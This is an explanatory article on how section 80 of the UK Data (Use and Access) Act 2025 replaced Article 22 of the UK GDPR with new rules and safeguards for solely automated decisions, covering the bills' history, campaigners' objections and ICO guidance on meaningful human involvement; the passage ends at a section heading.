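# Automated decisions under the UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

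## Article 22 and the three bills that set out to replace it

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person by technical means. In the United Kingdom, the rules on it are in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the country kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. Until February 2026, the central rule was Article 22, which restricted important decisions made about people without human involvement. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow organisations to make most such decisions if they put safeguards in place. A Conservative government first proposed the change, and a Labour government enacted it. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch, Liberty, Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project opposed it under both governments.

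An online loan application illustrates the legal terms. Someone applies on a lender's website, software searches their credit record, and the site immediately approves or refuses the loan. The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for doing so. The applicant is the data subject, the person whom the data are about. If the software predicts from the applicant's records whether they will repay, it is profiling them, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. Nobody at the lender reads the application before the refusal goes out, so the decision is solely automated. The decision is also significant, because a refusal affects the applicant about as seriously as a change in their legal position would.

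Article 22 applied only to decisions that were solely automated and had a legal or similarly significant effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave examples of each condition in *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), its guidance on the old law. A factory that sets each worker's pay from automatically monitored output is making solely automated decisions. If an HR manager reviews clocking-in data and then issues a warning for lateness, the decision is not solely automated, even if a machine flagged the employee. Human involvement counts only if the person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to change it. A ruling on housing benefit has a legal effect, and an aptitude test that alone determines who gets a job interview has a similarly significant one. A television programme recommendation probably has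 neither. Solely automated decisions often involve profiling, but they don't have to. For example, a computer that marks multiple-choice exam papers decides who passes without making predictions about the candidates.

### The old rule and its exceptions

The first paragraph of the old article, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces in its UK wording, gave the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The second paragraph lifted that restriction in three situations:

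- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller;
- domestic law required or authorised the decision, and that law also laid down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the data subject had given explicit consent.

So the lender had to show that it needed an automated decision to make the loan contract, or ask the applicant to agree to one. Either way, it owed the applicant safeguards. Under the minimum safeguards that the journalist Rijo (2026) lists in *Explaining automated decision-making*, people could have a human step in, put their side of the case and challenge the outcome. An applicant whom the software had refused because of a mistake in a credit file could ask a member of staff to look again. Where a law authorised the decision, that law had to provide the safeguards.

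Stricter rules applied to special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Controllers could use this data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Other articles of the regulation required controllers to disclose their use of automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The police and the intelligence services were subject to separate provisions in the Data Protection Act 2018, which section 80 also changes.

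### Why regulators read a right as a ban

The "right not to be subject to" an automated decision can mean two things. A lender might be free to automate decisions until an applicant objects, or it might be barred from automating them unless an exception applies, even if nobody has complained.

Regulators took the stricter view. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities whose 2017 guidelines shaped how the article was read across Europe, treated it as a prohibition, as Rijo reports. Those guidelines do not bind anyone in the UK after Brexit, though the ICO still called them potentially helpful. In *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, the ICO also told organisations "You can only carry out this type of decision-making" where an exception applied. The structure of the article supports this reading. If controllers had been free to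 go ahead until someone objected, they would hardly have needed an exception for people who had explicitly agreed.

Campaign groups also read Article 22 as a prohibition. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023) describes automated decision-making under the old law as "broadly prohibited with specific exceptions". That reading was always open to some dispute, and according to Rijo the European Commission later tried to change it in the EU. How large the British reform looks depends on which reading is used. If Article 22 was a ban, the new articles lift it for most decisions, whereas if it was only a right that people had to invoke, they mainly rearrange the protections.

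### The consultation and the Conservative bills, 2021 to 2024

The idea of scrapping Article 22 came from the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform. The government consulted the public on it in *Data: a new direction*, which ran from 10 September to 19 November 2021, as Adam and Kazim record in the *Law Gazette*. It asked how far respondents agreed that the article "should be removed", a question the civil liberties group Statewatch quotes in its submission. Removal would have let controllers take solely automated decisions on any of the ordinary lawful grounds for using personal data. Three days after the consultation closed, a minister told the House of Lords that it covered organisations' experience of navigating the terms "solely automated processing" and "similarly significant", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate* (2021).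 The government was therefore presenting Article 22 at least partly as a problem of unclear wording.

Big Brother Watch campaigns on civil liberties and privacy, mainly against state surveillance. According to its *Response to data law “reform” plans* (2022), it opposed the plans in a short response to the consultation and singled out Article 22 as the right to keep. Liberty, which also responded, is a membership organisation of campaigners, lawyers and policy specialists, and one of the country's oldest human rights bodies. The Public Law Project is a legal charity that works on fair decision-making by public bodies through casework, advocacy and research. Its response, *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport’s consultation* (2021), named government use of automated decisions as one of the charity's four core areas. Open Rights Group, founded in 2005, campaigns for privacy and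 free speech online. Its later evidence to Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, says the group organised an open letter in June 2022 in which more than 30 organisations complained that the government had failed to engage properly with civil society.

The government published its response to the consultation on 17 June 2022 and presented the first Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on 18 July. The taskforce had asked for Article 22 to be deleted, but Clause 11 rewrote it instead. The Public Law Project's *Individuals at risk following new data bill* called on Parliament to remove the clause and keep the article as a prohibition. Ministers paused the bill in September 2022, during Liz Truss's premiership. That autumn the new secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, told the Conservative Party conference that the government would replace the GDPR with a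 British system.

On 7 March 2023 all four groups acted together for the first time in this dispute. They and 22 other organisations, including trade unions and migrants' rights groups, wrote to Donelan asking the government to drop the bill and start again. Open Rights Group listed the complaints in its announcement, *26 civil society groups call on government to stop the Data Grab*. One was that the bill removed the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The others concerned the independence of the ICO, wider powers for ministers to approve new uses of data, and transfers of data abroad.

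Donelan introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill the next day. In her accompanying statement, *Wednesday 8th March 2023* (Donelan, 2023), she gave mainly economic reasons. She said the bill would use the freedom gained from Brexit, cut paperwork for researchers and businesses, especially small firms, and add £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years. She did not mention Article 22. The closest she came was a promise to "increase public and business confidence in AI technologies". Donelan also said that ministers had reworked the bill in a detailed process with industry, business, privacy and consumer groups. Big Brother Watch disputed this and reported little or no engagement with civil society or the public. The changes Donelan listed give the complaint some support, since most of them concern organisations' compliance costs and their certainty about the rules.

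In June 2023 the Public Law Project (2023) again recommended that Parliament preserve "the current prohibition" in Article 22. Liberty (2023) went further that month in its response to a separate government consultation on AI regulation. It told ministers to stop weakening the protections on automated decisions and argued for extending them to decisions in which a human plays some part. Liberty had also sought stronger protections while Parliament was considering the Data Protection Act 2018, when it supported an unsuccessful amendment to protect people from solely automated decisions that engage their rights under the Human Rights Act.

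The No. 2 Bill reached committee stage in the House of Lords, where peers were debating it in March 2024. It fell in the wash-up, the last days before an election, when the parties settle which unfinished bills to pass. Labour came to power in the general election of July 2024.

### Labour's bill and the Act, 2024 to 2026

Labour introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill on 23 October 2024. According to the peer Holmes, the government's stated aims were to use data to help the economy grow, to make government more modern and digital, and to improve people's lives. The bill had 138 clauses, on subjects as varied as digital identity and data sharing, and these aims explain the automated decision-making clause only in general terms. That clause, now numbered 80, came largely from the Conservative bill. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) lists it among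 the proposals that Labour had revived.

Another of them was the "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose listed in law, such as crime prevention, for which a controller may use data without weighing it against the person's interests. After the change of government, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch led the new bill through the Lords for Labour, although she had said from the opposition benches in March 2024 that she saw no strong reason for the power to add to that list.

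Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* came out the day the bill was published, and a joint letter followed on 6 December. Nineteen organisations and 34 individuals, most of them academics, signed the letter to Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology (Open Rights Group, 2024). The organisations included Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project, but not Liberty. The letter was milder than the 2023 one, which had called on Donelan to scrap a whole bill. The signatories accepted that AI brings benefits and asked Kyle to re-examine the clauses. Their main example was the algorithm that assigned A-level results in 2020. They wrote that a student could challenge such a decision under Article 22 but not under the new rules. That overstates the case against the law as it passed, because Article 22C requires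 controllers to let people contest solely automated decisions.

In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones led the resistance, arguing in committee on 16 December 2024 that the clause should be removed from the bill. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, supported him and deplored "the retrograde step of watering down Article 22", as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records. At report stage on 21 January 2025, Clement-Jones (2025) tabled Amendment 33 to remove the whole clause. Big Brother Watch names nine bodies that supported its removal: the four campaign groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, Defend Digital Me, Privacy International and Worker Info Exchange. Open Rights Group wanted to go further than the old law. Its briefing for peers, *Digital Privacy*, asked the government to consider extending Article 22 to partly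 automated decisions, much as Liberty had proposed in 2023.

The clause survived, and the campaign moved to the Commons. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues urged the committee of MPs examining the bill to restore stronger protections. Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project also signed that letter, but Liberty again did not. All four groups joined again to write about the bill's separate rules for the police. In *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making*, Vincent, Cross, Mullen and colleagues (2025) wrote to Kyle and the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, on 2 April. They had emailed a nearly identical version on 21 March, and the April letter added one signatory, the Zahid Mubarek Trust.

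Liberty's position on clause 80 as a whole is therefore less well documented than that of the other three. Liberty's *Data protection* (2021), a web page collecting its briefings on the subject, lists its response to the 2021 consultation but nothing on any of the bills. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, signed the policing letter, but that letter deals only with law enforcement. The evidence that Liberty supported removing the whole clause is Big Brother Watch's list, which agrees with what Liberty had told ministers in June 2023.

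The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Section 80 took effect for limited purposes that day, and the government brought it fully into force on 5 February 2026.

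## From a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards

Section 80 of the Act replaced the general restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 with two narrower ones in Article 22B. The Act does not expressly permit automated decisions, but removing the general restriction allows a controller to automate any decision that falls outside the narrower two, as long as it complies with ordinary data protection law and provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

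### The new test in four questions

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a controller has to ask:

1. Is the decision significant? If not, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply.
2. Is it solely automated, meaning that no human has any meaningful involvement in taking it? If a human does, the two articles again do not apply.
3. Does the decision rest, even partly, on special category data? If so, the controller may automate it only if it meets one of two conditions.
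4. Does the controller rely, even partly, on a recognised legitimate interest to process the data for the decision? If so, it may not automate the decision at all.

The first two questions largely restate the old law. The main changes are in the last two, because under Article 22 a controller needed an exception whatever kind of data it used.

One condition for special category data is that the decision rests entirely on data whose processing the person has explicitly consented to. A controller that adds data from another source without asking does not meet this condition. Under the alternative condition, the decision must be necessary for making or carrying out a contract between the person and a controller, or be required or authorised by law. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g) of the UK GDPR. These limits are close to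 the old ones, and the government presented them as a continuation of the existing law.

The bar in Article 22B(4), on recognised legitimate interests, is new and has no exceptions, so even explicit consent does not lift it. It covers personal data of every kind, although Big Brother Watch described it in 2025 as a rule about special category data. The group also read the bar as a tacit admission that these purposes carry higher risks, which is plausible, since a controller relying on one of them does not have to weigh its purpose against the person's interests. The bar may be easy to avoid, however, because a controller willing to do that weighing can often rely on its ordinary legitimate interests instead.

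### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs. Its software scores each applicant's CV and online test and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. Nobody at the company looks at the rejected applications, so each rejection is a solely automated decision under either law. It is also a significant one under either law, because losing the chance of a job is a similarly significant effect.

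Under Article 22, the retailer needed one of the three exceptions. It could have argued that it had to automate the sifting to hire anyone, which is easier to defend with 2,000 applicants than with forty. It could also have asked for explicit consent, but applicants who expect to be rejected if they refuse are unlikely to be choosing freely. Without an exception, the rejection was unlawful even if the software had scored everyone fairly.

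Under the new articles, the retailer needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, most likely its legitimate interests. It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If it does, the lack of human involvement in the original decision is no longer in itself a ground for complaint.

If the software also uses answers to a health questionnaire, the decision rests partly on special category data, and the retailer needs explicit consent to the use of all the personal data used to produce the score. Otherwise it has to show both a substantial public interest and contractual necessity, which is unlikely for routine warehouse recruitment. If the retailer instead screens applicants for past fraud and relies on crime prevention as a recognised legitimate interest, Article 22B(4) prevents it from leaving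 the rejection to the software. A postcode is ordinary data, even where it gives a fair indication of an applicant's ethnicity.

### The objection that the default has been reversed

In May 2023 Big Brother Watch told MPs that the Conservative clause would "invert" the protections of Article 22, and it used the same word about Labour's clause in February 2025. Public Law Project's *evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2023) made the same objection, warning that the bill "reverses the presumption" against solely automated decisions. Liberty also backed the removal of clause 80, according to Big Brother Watch. The government hardly disputed the direction of the change. Its human rights memorandum, which Big Brother Watch quotes, described the aim as "authorising ADM for all purposes".

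The default determines who has to act. Big Brother Watch argued that under a ban, people do not have to prove discrimination, because the automated decision is itself a breach unless the controller has an exception. Once automation is lawful, someone has to notice that a decision was wrong and challenge it. The 2025 joint letter to the Commons committee, *Data Use and Access Bill*, added that an organisation that needed an exception had to think about its use of automation beforehand and document it. Under the new rules, weak safeguards may come to light only after the system has started making decisions about people. This is probably the best argument for the old default, since it holds even if every safeguard in Article 22C works as intended.

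The groups also objected that Article 22B protects too little data. A name or occupation can be a proxy for sex, and a postcode for race. The joint letter also mentioned regional accents and inferred emotions. The government's impact assessment accepted that automated decisions are more likely to discriminate by race, gender and age, and it offered the limits on special category data as the remedy. But special category data includes neither gender nor age. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* rejected the remedy because of this gap and because of proxies. It asked Parliament to apply Article 22B to all significant decisions, which would have restored a general ban.

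The human rights memorandum also predicted more automated decisions, mostly by private organisations, and said this would generally not raise concerns under the European Convention on Human Rights. Big Brother Watch called that approach dangerously negligent. Baroness Jones gave a partial answer in the Lords on 16 December 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024). She accepted that people generally cannot sue private bodies for breaching convention rights, but said they can sue them for breaching the data protection laws that give effect to those rights. Being able to sue helps only where a decision breaks data protection law, and fewer decisions do so under clause 80. Equality law still applies to private companies, as Big Brother Watch itself pointed out.

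### The cases of harm

Of the campaigners' examples, Australia's Robodebt scheme best supports the case for a ban. According to the Public Law Project, a solely automated data-matching service wrongly demanded benefit repayments from more than 300,000 people. Article 22 never applied in Australia, but the scheme shows what can go wrong when a public body automates such decisions without human oversight.

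Other systems only picked people out for investigation. A Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) algorithm wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible housing benefit fraud and error. In the Netherlands, the SyRI system used data such as household water consumption to identify suspected benefit fraud, and officials then visited people's homes. Both cases show that ordinary data can lead to serious intrusion, but they are weaker evidence for keeping Article 22, which may not have covered such flags if officials made the decisions that followed. The Public Law Project itself notes that the DWP cites human involvement as a key safeguard.

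The old right worked in the platform-work cases. British drivers took Uber and Ola to court in the Netherlands, where the companies controlled the drivers' data. The court ruled against automated dismissals, pay setting and pay deductions, and against the profiling used to allocate work, according to *Data Use and Access Bill*. The Italian data protection authority also ruled against Deliveroo over a system called Frank, which managed more than 8,000 riders. The signatories warned that British workers could lose such protection. Under the new articles, a platform in the UK could use ordinary data to automate a dismissal. The driver could contest it and ask for a human to intervene, but could no longer win simply because no exception allowed the company to automate the decision.

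### Could a student still challenge an A-level grade?

The algorithm behind the 2020 A-level results lowered the grades of many disadvantaged students. The Public Law Project says it did so without using sensitive data, so a similar system would fall outside the special category rule today. Even so, people could challenge such a grade under the bill, contrary to the claim in the joint letter that Open Rights Group published in December 2024.

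The right to contest in Article 22C(2)(d) covers every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data. The 2020 grades may not have been solely automated, but in that case Article 22 would not have helped the students either. Big Brother Watch, which signed the letter, had already described the same right in its 2023 briefing on the Conservative bill, so the right was not a late concession.

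A student does lose the argument that the grades should never have been left to an algorithm. Under Article 22, the body awarding the grades would have needed an exception, and a successful challenge on that ground could have undermined the whole exercise. But a challenge under Article 22C starts from one student's grade. Open Rights Group's *Briefing* for the bill's second reading made the more accurate complaint that clause 80 leaves individuals to scrutinise and contest decisions taken by systems outside their control.

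### What ministers and industry replied

Baroness Jones defended the change at second reading in the Lords on 19 November 2024, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. She said Article 22 was unclear and that organisations did not know when they could automate decisions or which safeguards they then had to provide. Some responded with what she called "hollow attempts at token human involvement". She said the bill would set out the safeguards more clearly and allow automated decisions in more circumstances.

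The point about token involvement has some force. A rule that forbids automation unless a human takes part gives companies a reason to put someone in front of a screen to press "approve". But Parliament could have made the law clearer by defining meaningful human involvement while keeping the ban, which is roughly what the Public Law Project wanted. The charity also complained that ministers kept answering a different question. Jones had said in committee that clause 80 was meant to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that a machine would not decide people's futures. But Article 22B allows a machine to do so when the decision uses ordinary data, and the new definition only determines whether the safeguards apply.

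techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supported the reform as a risk-based approach. It said organisations would be able to automate more widely in low-risk cases, which make up most uses, and gave the examples of personalised services, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks. High-risk decisions, such as those on mortgages and employment, would carry safeguards. techUK also quoted the ICO's view that the approach "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for special category data.

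Much of this is irrelevant to the dispute. Article 22 never restricted decisions without a legal or similarly significant effect, so companies could already automate logins and most personalisation. The same applies to techUK's example of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which cut the processing time for paper letters by 90% by sorting and digitising them automatically. The reform matters for the decisions techUK classes as high-risk, where techUK's better arguments are consistency and speed. Software applies the same rules to everyone, and an organisation can review and correct those rules. The Public Law Project accepts that automation can make decisions quicker, cheaper and more consistent, but warns that it can also repeat a mistake across many decisions.

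techUK's case for fighting fraud runs into a further difficulty. It cites a DWP estimate that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31, and it expects benefits from combining automated decisions with recognised legitimate interests. Article 22B(4) rules out that combination for significant decisions unless a human is meaningfully involved. An algorithm may select a claim for someone to examine, but a controller relying on a recognised legitimate interest cannot let it stop the payment by itself.

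### Attempts to remove or amend the clause

MPs first tried to change the Conservative clause in committee on 16 May 2023. Amendment 78 (Parallel Parliament, 2023) would have extended the new articles to "decision subjects" as well as data subjects, to protect people affected by decisions based on other people's data. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party (SNP) gave the example of an electricity company that uses some customers' consumption data to set the hours of cheap tariffs for all customers. The Act still refers only to data subjects. Monaghan also proposed a duty to inform people of every significant automated decision about them, but did not press it to a vote. The minister, Sir John Whittingdale, replied that Article 22C already covered this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*.

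The Commons voted twice on the clause on 29 November 2023. The data governance campaign group Connected by Data gives the figures in its *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). MPs rejected an SNP amendment to remove the new rules on automated decisions by 279 votes to 37. Labour and the Liberal Democrats did not take part in that vote. MPs also rejected, by 273 to 195, an amendment from Labour's Chris Bryant to extend the protections to partly automated decisions. Labour argued that the UK was making fully automated decisions easier while most of the world was making them harder. The government answered that partly automated decisions already had meaningful human involvement.

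That answer depends on officials exercising their own judgement when software gives them a recommendation. The Public Law Project gives the counterexample of the Home Office's visa streaming tool, which sorted applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. At the Croydon decision-making centre in 2019, officials refused 45% of red applications and 0.5% of green ones. Riskier applications should be refused more often, so the gap does not prove that officials merely followed the colours. But the Home Office's own guidance contained evidence that they treated the rating as a default assessment. The department suspended the tool in August 2020 after a legal challenge alleging discrimination by nationality.

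Labour did not revive its extension once in government. Its bill also kept essentially the same wording on permission as the Conservative bill. Big Brother Watch's briefings on the two bills describe the same conditions for special category data and the same bar on relying on recognised legitimate interests. The bills differ mainly in the powers they give ministers to change the safeguards.

In the Lords, the Liberal Democrats tried to remove clause 80, while the Conservatives tried to add to it. On 21 January 2025 Viscount Camrose, who had handled the previous bill as a minister, moved an amendment that would have kept the new permission but required AI used in automated decisions to have "due regard" for five principles, including fairness, transparency and redress. Peers rejected it by 112 votes to 79, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Conservatives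 cast 70 of the votes in favour and Labour 109 of those against, while no Liberal Democrat voted.

### The departure from EU law

The EU still has the original Article 22, so the UK now has a looser rule than its largest trading partner. This matters commercially because the EU's adequacy decisions let organisations send personal data from the EU to the UK without arranging extra legal protection for each transfer. Those decisions are based on the European Commission's finding that the UK protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard.

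Open Rights Group warned that the bill would open the way for a challenge to the UK's adequacy decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. It estimated that losing the decision would cost the UK £1 billion to £1.6 billion, with compliance costs of at least £10,000 for a small business. The group said clause 80 was part of the problem, but that people in the EU were mainly worried about the bill's powers for ministers to rewrite data protection rules.

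Lord Clement-Jones proposed that the government publish an assessment of how the bill would affect the UK's data adequacy status before the EU's review, then due by June 2025. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Jones refused. She said ministers had designed the bill with adequacy in mind and had changed proposals that concerned the EU. She also said they should not interfere while the review was under way. Lord Thomas was disappointed, and compared the assessment to a full medical, which people normally have before they are found to be ill.

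In June 2025 the Commission extended its existing adequacy decisions by six months so that it could examine the new law. In December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031, as the government had been confident it would. Open Rights Group's warning, however, was about the Court of Justice, which can strike down an adequacy decision that the Commission has approved, as it did in 2015 and 2020 with two successive arrangements for the United States.

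## Human involvement and the right to challenge a decision

The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. If a manager at the retailer properly considers every low-scoring application before a decision goes out, the applicants have no right under that article to get an explanation, request a review or challenge the decision, however much the software influenced the manager.

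### When a human's part is meaningful

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Article 22A into the UK GDPR. Under that article, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. It does not specify which way profiling should count. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation, but for now controllers have to rely mostly on the regulator's interpretation.

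The ICO published that interpretation as draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The draft uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). According to one of its chapters, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), human involvement must be active and more than token. As in the 2022 guidance, it counts only if the reviewer acts before the decision takes effect and has discretion to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and should consider the data behind the decision.

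The ICO expects controllers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so checking a sample is not enough. If a manager at the retailer reviews one rejected application in twenty, the other nineteen applicants have still received solely automated decisions. Designing the software or typing in the data does not change this, because neither lets anyone alter the result for a particular applicant.

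The ICO treats heavy profiling as a reason to doubt the human's role, since a reviewer often cannot explain or challenge a complex profile. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe, and bases the premium on the resulting risk score. An employee could look at each score before the quote went out and still have no grounds to disagree with it.

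The draft also narrows what counts as a decision, a word the UK GDPR does not define. For the ICO, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information in some way, beyond applying a rule that a human has already set. A payment system that rejects cards a business has chosen not to accept is only applying such a rule. A lettings platform's system makes a decision when it weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and blocks a lease as a result.

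The retailer's scoring of CVs and tests is an evaluation of this kind. But if the retailer automatically rejected everyone who answered "no" to a question about night shifts, it could say that it was only applying its own rule, and those applicants might get no safeguards. The boundary is hard to draw, because the ICO's 2022 guidance counted computer marking of multiple-choice exams as automated decision-making, although a mark scheme is also a rule that people set in advance.

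The ICO takes a more generous view of which decisions are significant. It says that even freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can qualify. A controller that cannot confidently tell which people a decision will seriously affect should give everyone the safeguards.

### The rejected applicant's four safeguards

If nobody at the retailer looked at an applicant's file before the rejection went out, the applicant is entitled to all four safeguards in Article 22C, which the ICO explains in another chapter of the draft.

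**Information.** Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the retailer must explain this particular rejection, and repeating its privacy notice is not enough. It might have to tell the applicant that the software scored the CV and the online test, and that a two-year gap in employment brought the total below the cut-off. It should also disclose any profiling and any influence from another organisation's data. The retailer must explain how to challenge the result, preferably in the same message. It therefore needs to understand what determined the score, and the ICO recommends a system that keeps an audit trail.

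Clement-Jones warned the Lords in January 2025 that people might not be told about automated decisions and so could not exercise their rights. The duty to inform formally addresses that objection, but it helps only if the controller recognises that its decision is solely automated.

The applicant can make representations, which means giving their side and supplying information that the retailer missed, for example that they spent the two years caring for a parent. The ICO lets controllers choose how to receive representations, but asks them to consider the person's needs and how far the controller could still reverse the decision's effects in the time available.

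**Human intervention** lets the applicant have a person review the rejection, with a real possibility of changing it. It happens after the decision and only if the applicant asks. The ICO distinguishes it from human involvement, which happens during the original decision and takes that decision outside Article 22C.

Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described this as a right to "meaningful human intervention", but that part of Article 22C does not use the word "meaningful". The ICO sets much the same requirement by ruling out token reviews. The reviewer should have all the data the system used, consider the applicant's new evidence and be free to reach a different result. The ICO also advises controllers to monitor how often reviewers overturn decisions, since frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. If enough applicants complain,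 this monitoring could also help those who do not.

The retailer must have a process for challenging or appealing against the rejection and must tell the applicant about it. The ICO says the process need not be complicated and that people may in practice make representations, ask for a review and contest the decision all at once. Article 22C does not require an independent person to hear the appeal. Nor does it entitle an applicant who appeals successfully to an interview, so the retailer could reconsider the application properly and reject it again.

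The retailer must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the applicant has made several requests. By then it may have filled the warehouse job, and Article 22C does not require it to keep the vacancy open. A refused borrower can usually apply again, so delay harms the job applicant's right more than the borrower's.

Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C fall in the higher tier of fines, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. An employer that provides no safeguards because it wrongly believes a human made its decisions faces the same maximum fine as one that unlawfully automates decisions using health data.

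### What employers told the ICO

That mistake seems to be common in recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on the same day as the draft guidance, concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. More than 30 employers spoke voluntarily to the ICO for the report between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO also held a roundtable and drew on research into public attitudes, which included the views of graduates, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

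Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review each candidate's suitability score, usually on a dashboard, and then manually choose who went through. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

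In the ICO's case study, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different rights, and a human is more likely to have paid attention to the successful applicant.

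The ICO gave employers the choice of ensuring meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or accepting that the decisions are automated and providing the Article 22C safeguards. Many may prefer the second option, since they bought the tools to save labour.

The ICO said that its study was not an audit or investigation. It did not publish how many of the employers were taking solely automated decisions, so "many" could mean a dozen or nearly all of them. The employers were volunteers and may have been more careful than average, in which case the problem is more widespread than the study suggests, but 30 employers are too few to give a rate for the whole economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a company that runs background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. This also suggests that many employers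 take solely automated decisions, though it relies on self-reports.

The ICO finished gathering its evidence in January 2026, before the new articles came fully into force on 5 February. The employers were therefore operating under the old Article 22, which allowed these decisions only under an exception. The study largely supports Baroness Jones's argument that the old law encouraged token involvement. It also shows that employers were already failing to recognise solely automated decisions when such decisions were mostly unlawful, and the new safeguards depend on employers recognising them.

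### Should a human's part end the protection?

Open Rights Group wanted the law to avoid the problem by covering partly automated decisions too. The ICO had taken a similar position in 2021, when the government consulted on removing Article 22. Under such a rule, the red candidates would get an explanation and a review whether or not the manager had read their answers, so nobody would need to find out what the manager did.

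The Conservative government replied in 2023 that partly automated decisions already had meaningful human involvement. This is nearly true by definition, because a decision with only token involvement counts as solely automated and attracts the safeguards. But the employers in the ICO's study also believed that their involvement was meaningful, and their candidates could hardly have known otherwise. A better argument against extending the safeguards to partly automated decisions is that software plays some part in most office decisions. Parliament would therefore have needed another threshold, perhaps based on how strongly the software influenced the result, and organisations would have argued about that instead.

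The Public Law Project thought the safeguards could have been clearer. Article 22C names four things that a controller must provide, but sets no deadline and does not specify what an explanation must contain or who is fit to carry out a review. Article 22D lets ministers add such requirements by regulation, and the ICO's draft already addresses many of these points. Baroness Jones had promised that the reform would make the law clearer, but three months after the new articles took effect, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) recorded that organisations still complained of regulatory uncertainty and that levels of human oversight varied widely.

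Critics also wanted Parliament to define human involvement in the Act. Ministers kept the open wording and took a power to specify by regulation what does or does not count. An open test can adapt to new kinds of software, and the ICO's criteria show that a regulator can make it reasonably concrete. But a definition in the Act would have bound controllers, whereas most of the ICO's criteria only set out what controllers "should" do.

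The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee wrote that including a person in the process does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026) added in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a government department but was writing in a personal capacity.

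Even a well-trained reviewer may not be much of a safeguard. Crick cites a 2022 study by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight many of these policies expect, and that their presence can give false reassurance about a flawed system. If Green is right, stricter criteria for human involvement would help less than campaigners hope, and it would be unwise to withdraw the rights to an explanation and a challenge just because a human took part.

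The government had two months to answer the committee. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Officials who rely on a machine's advice

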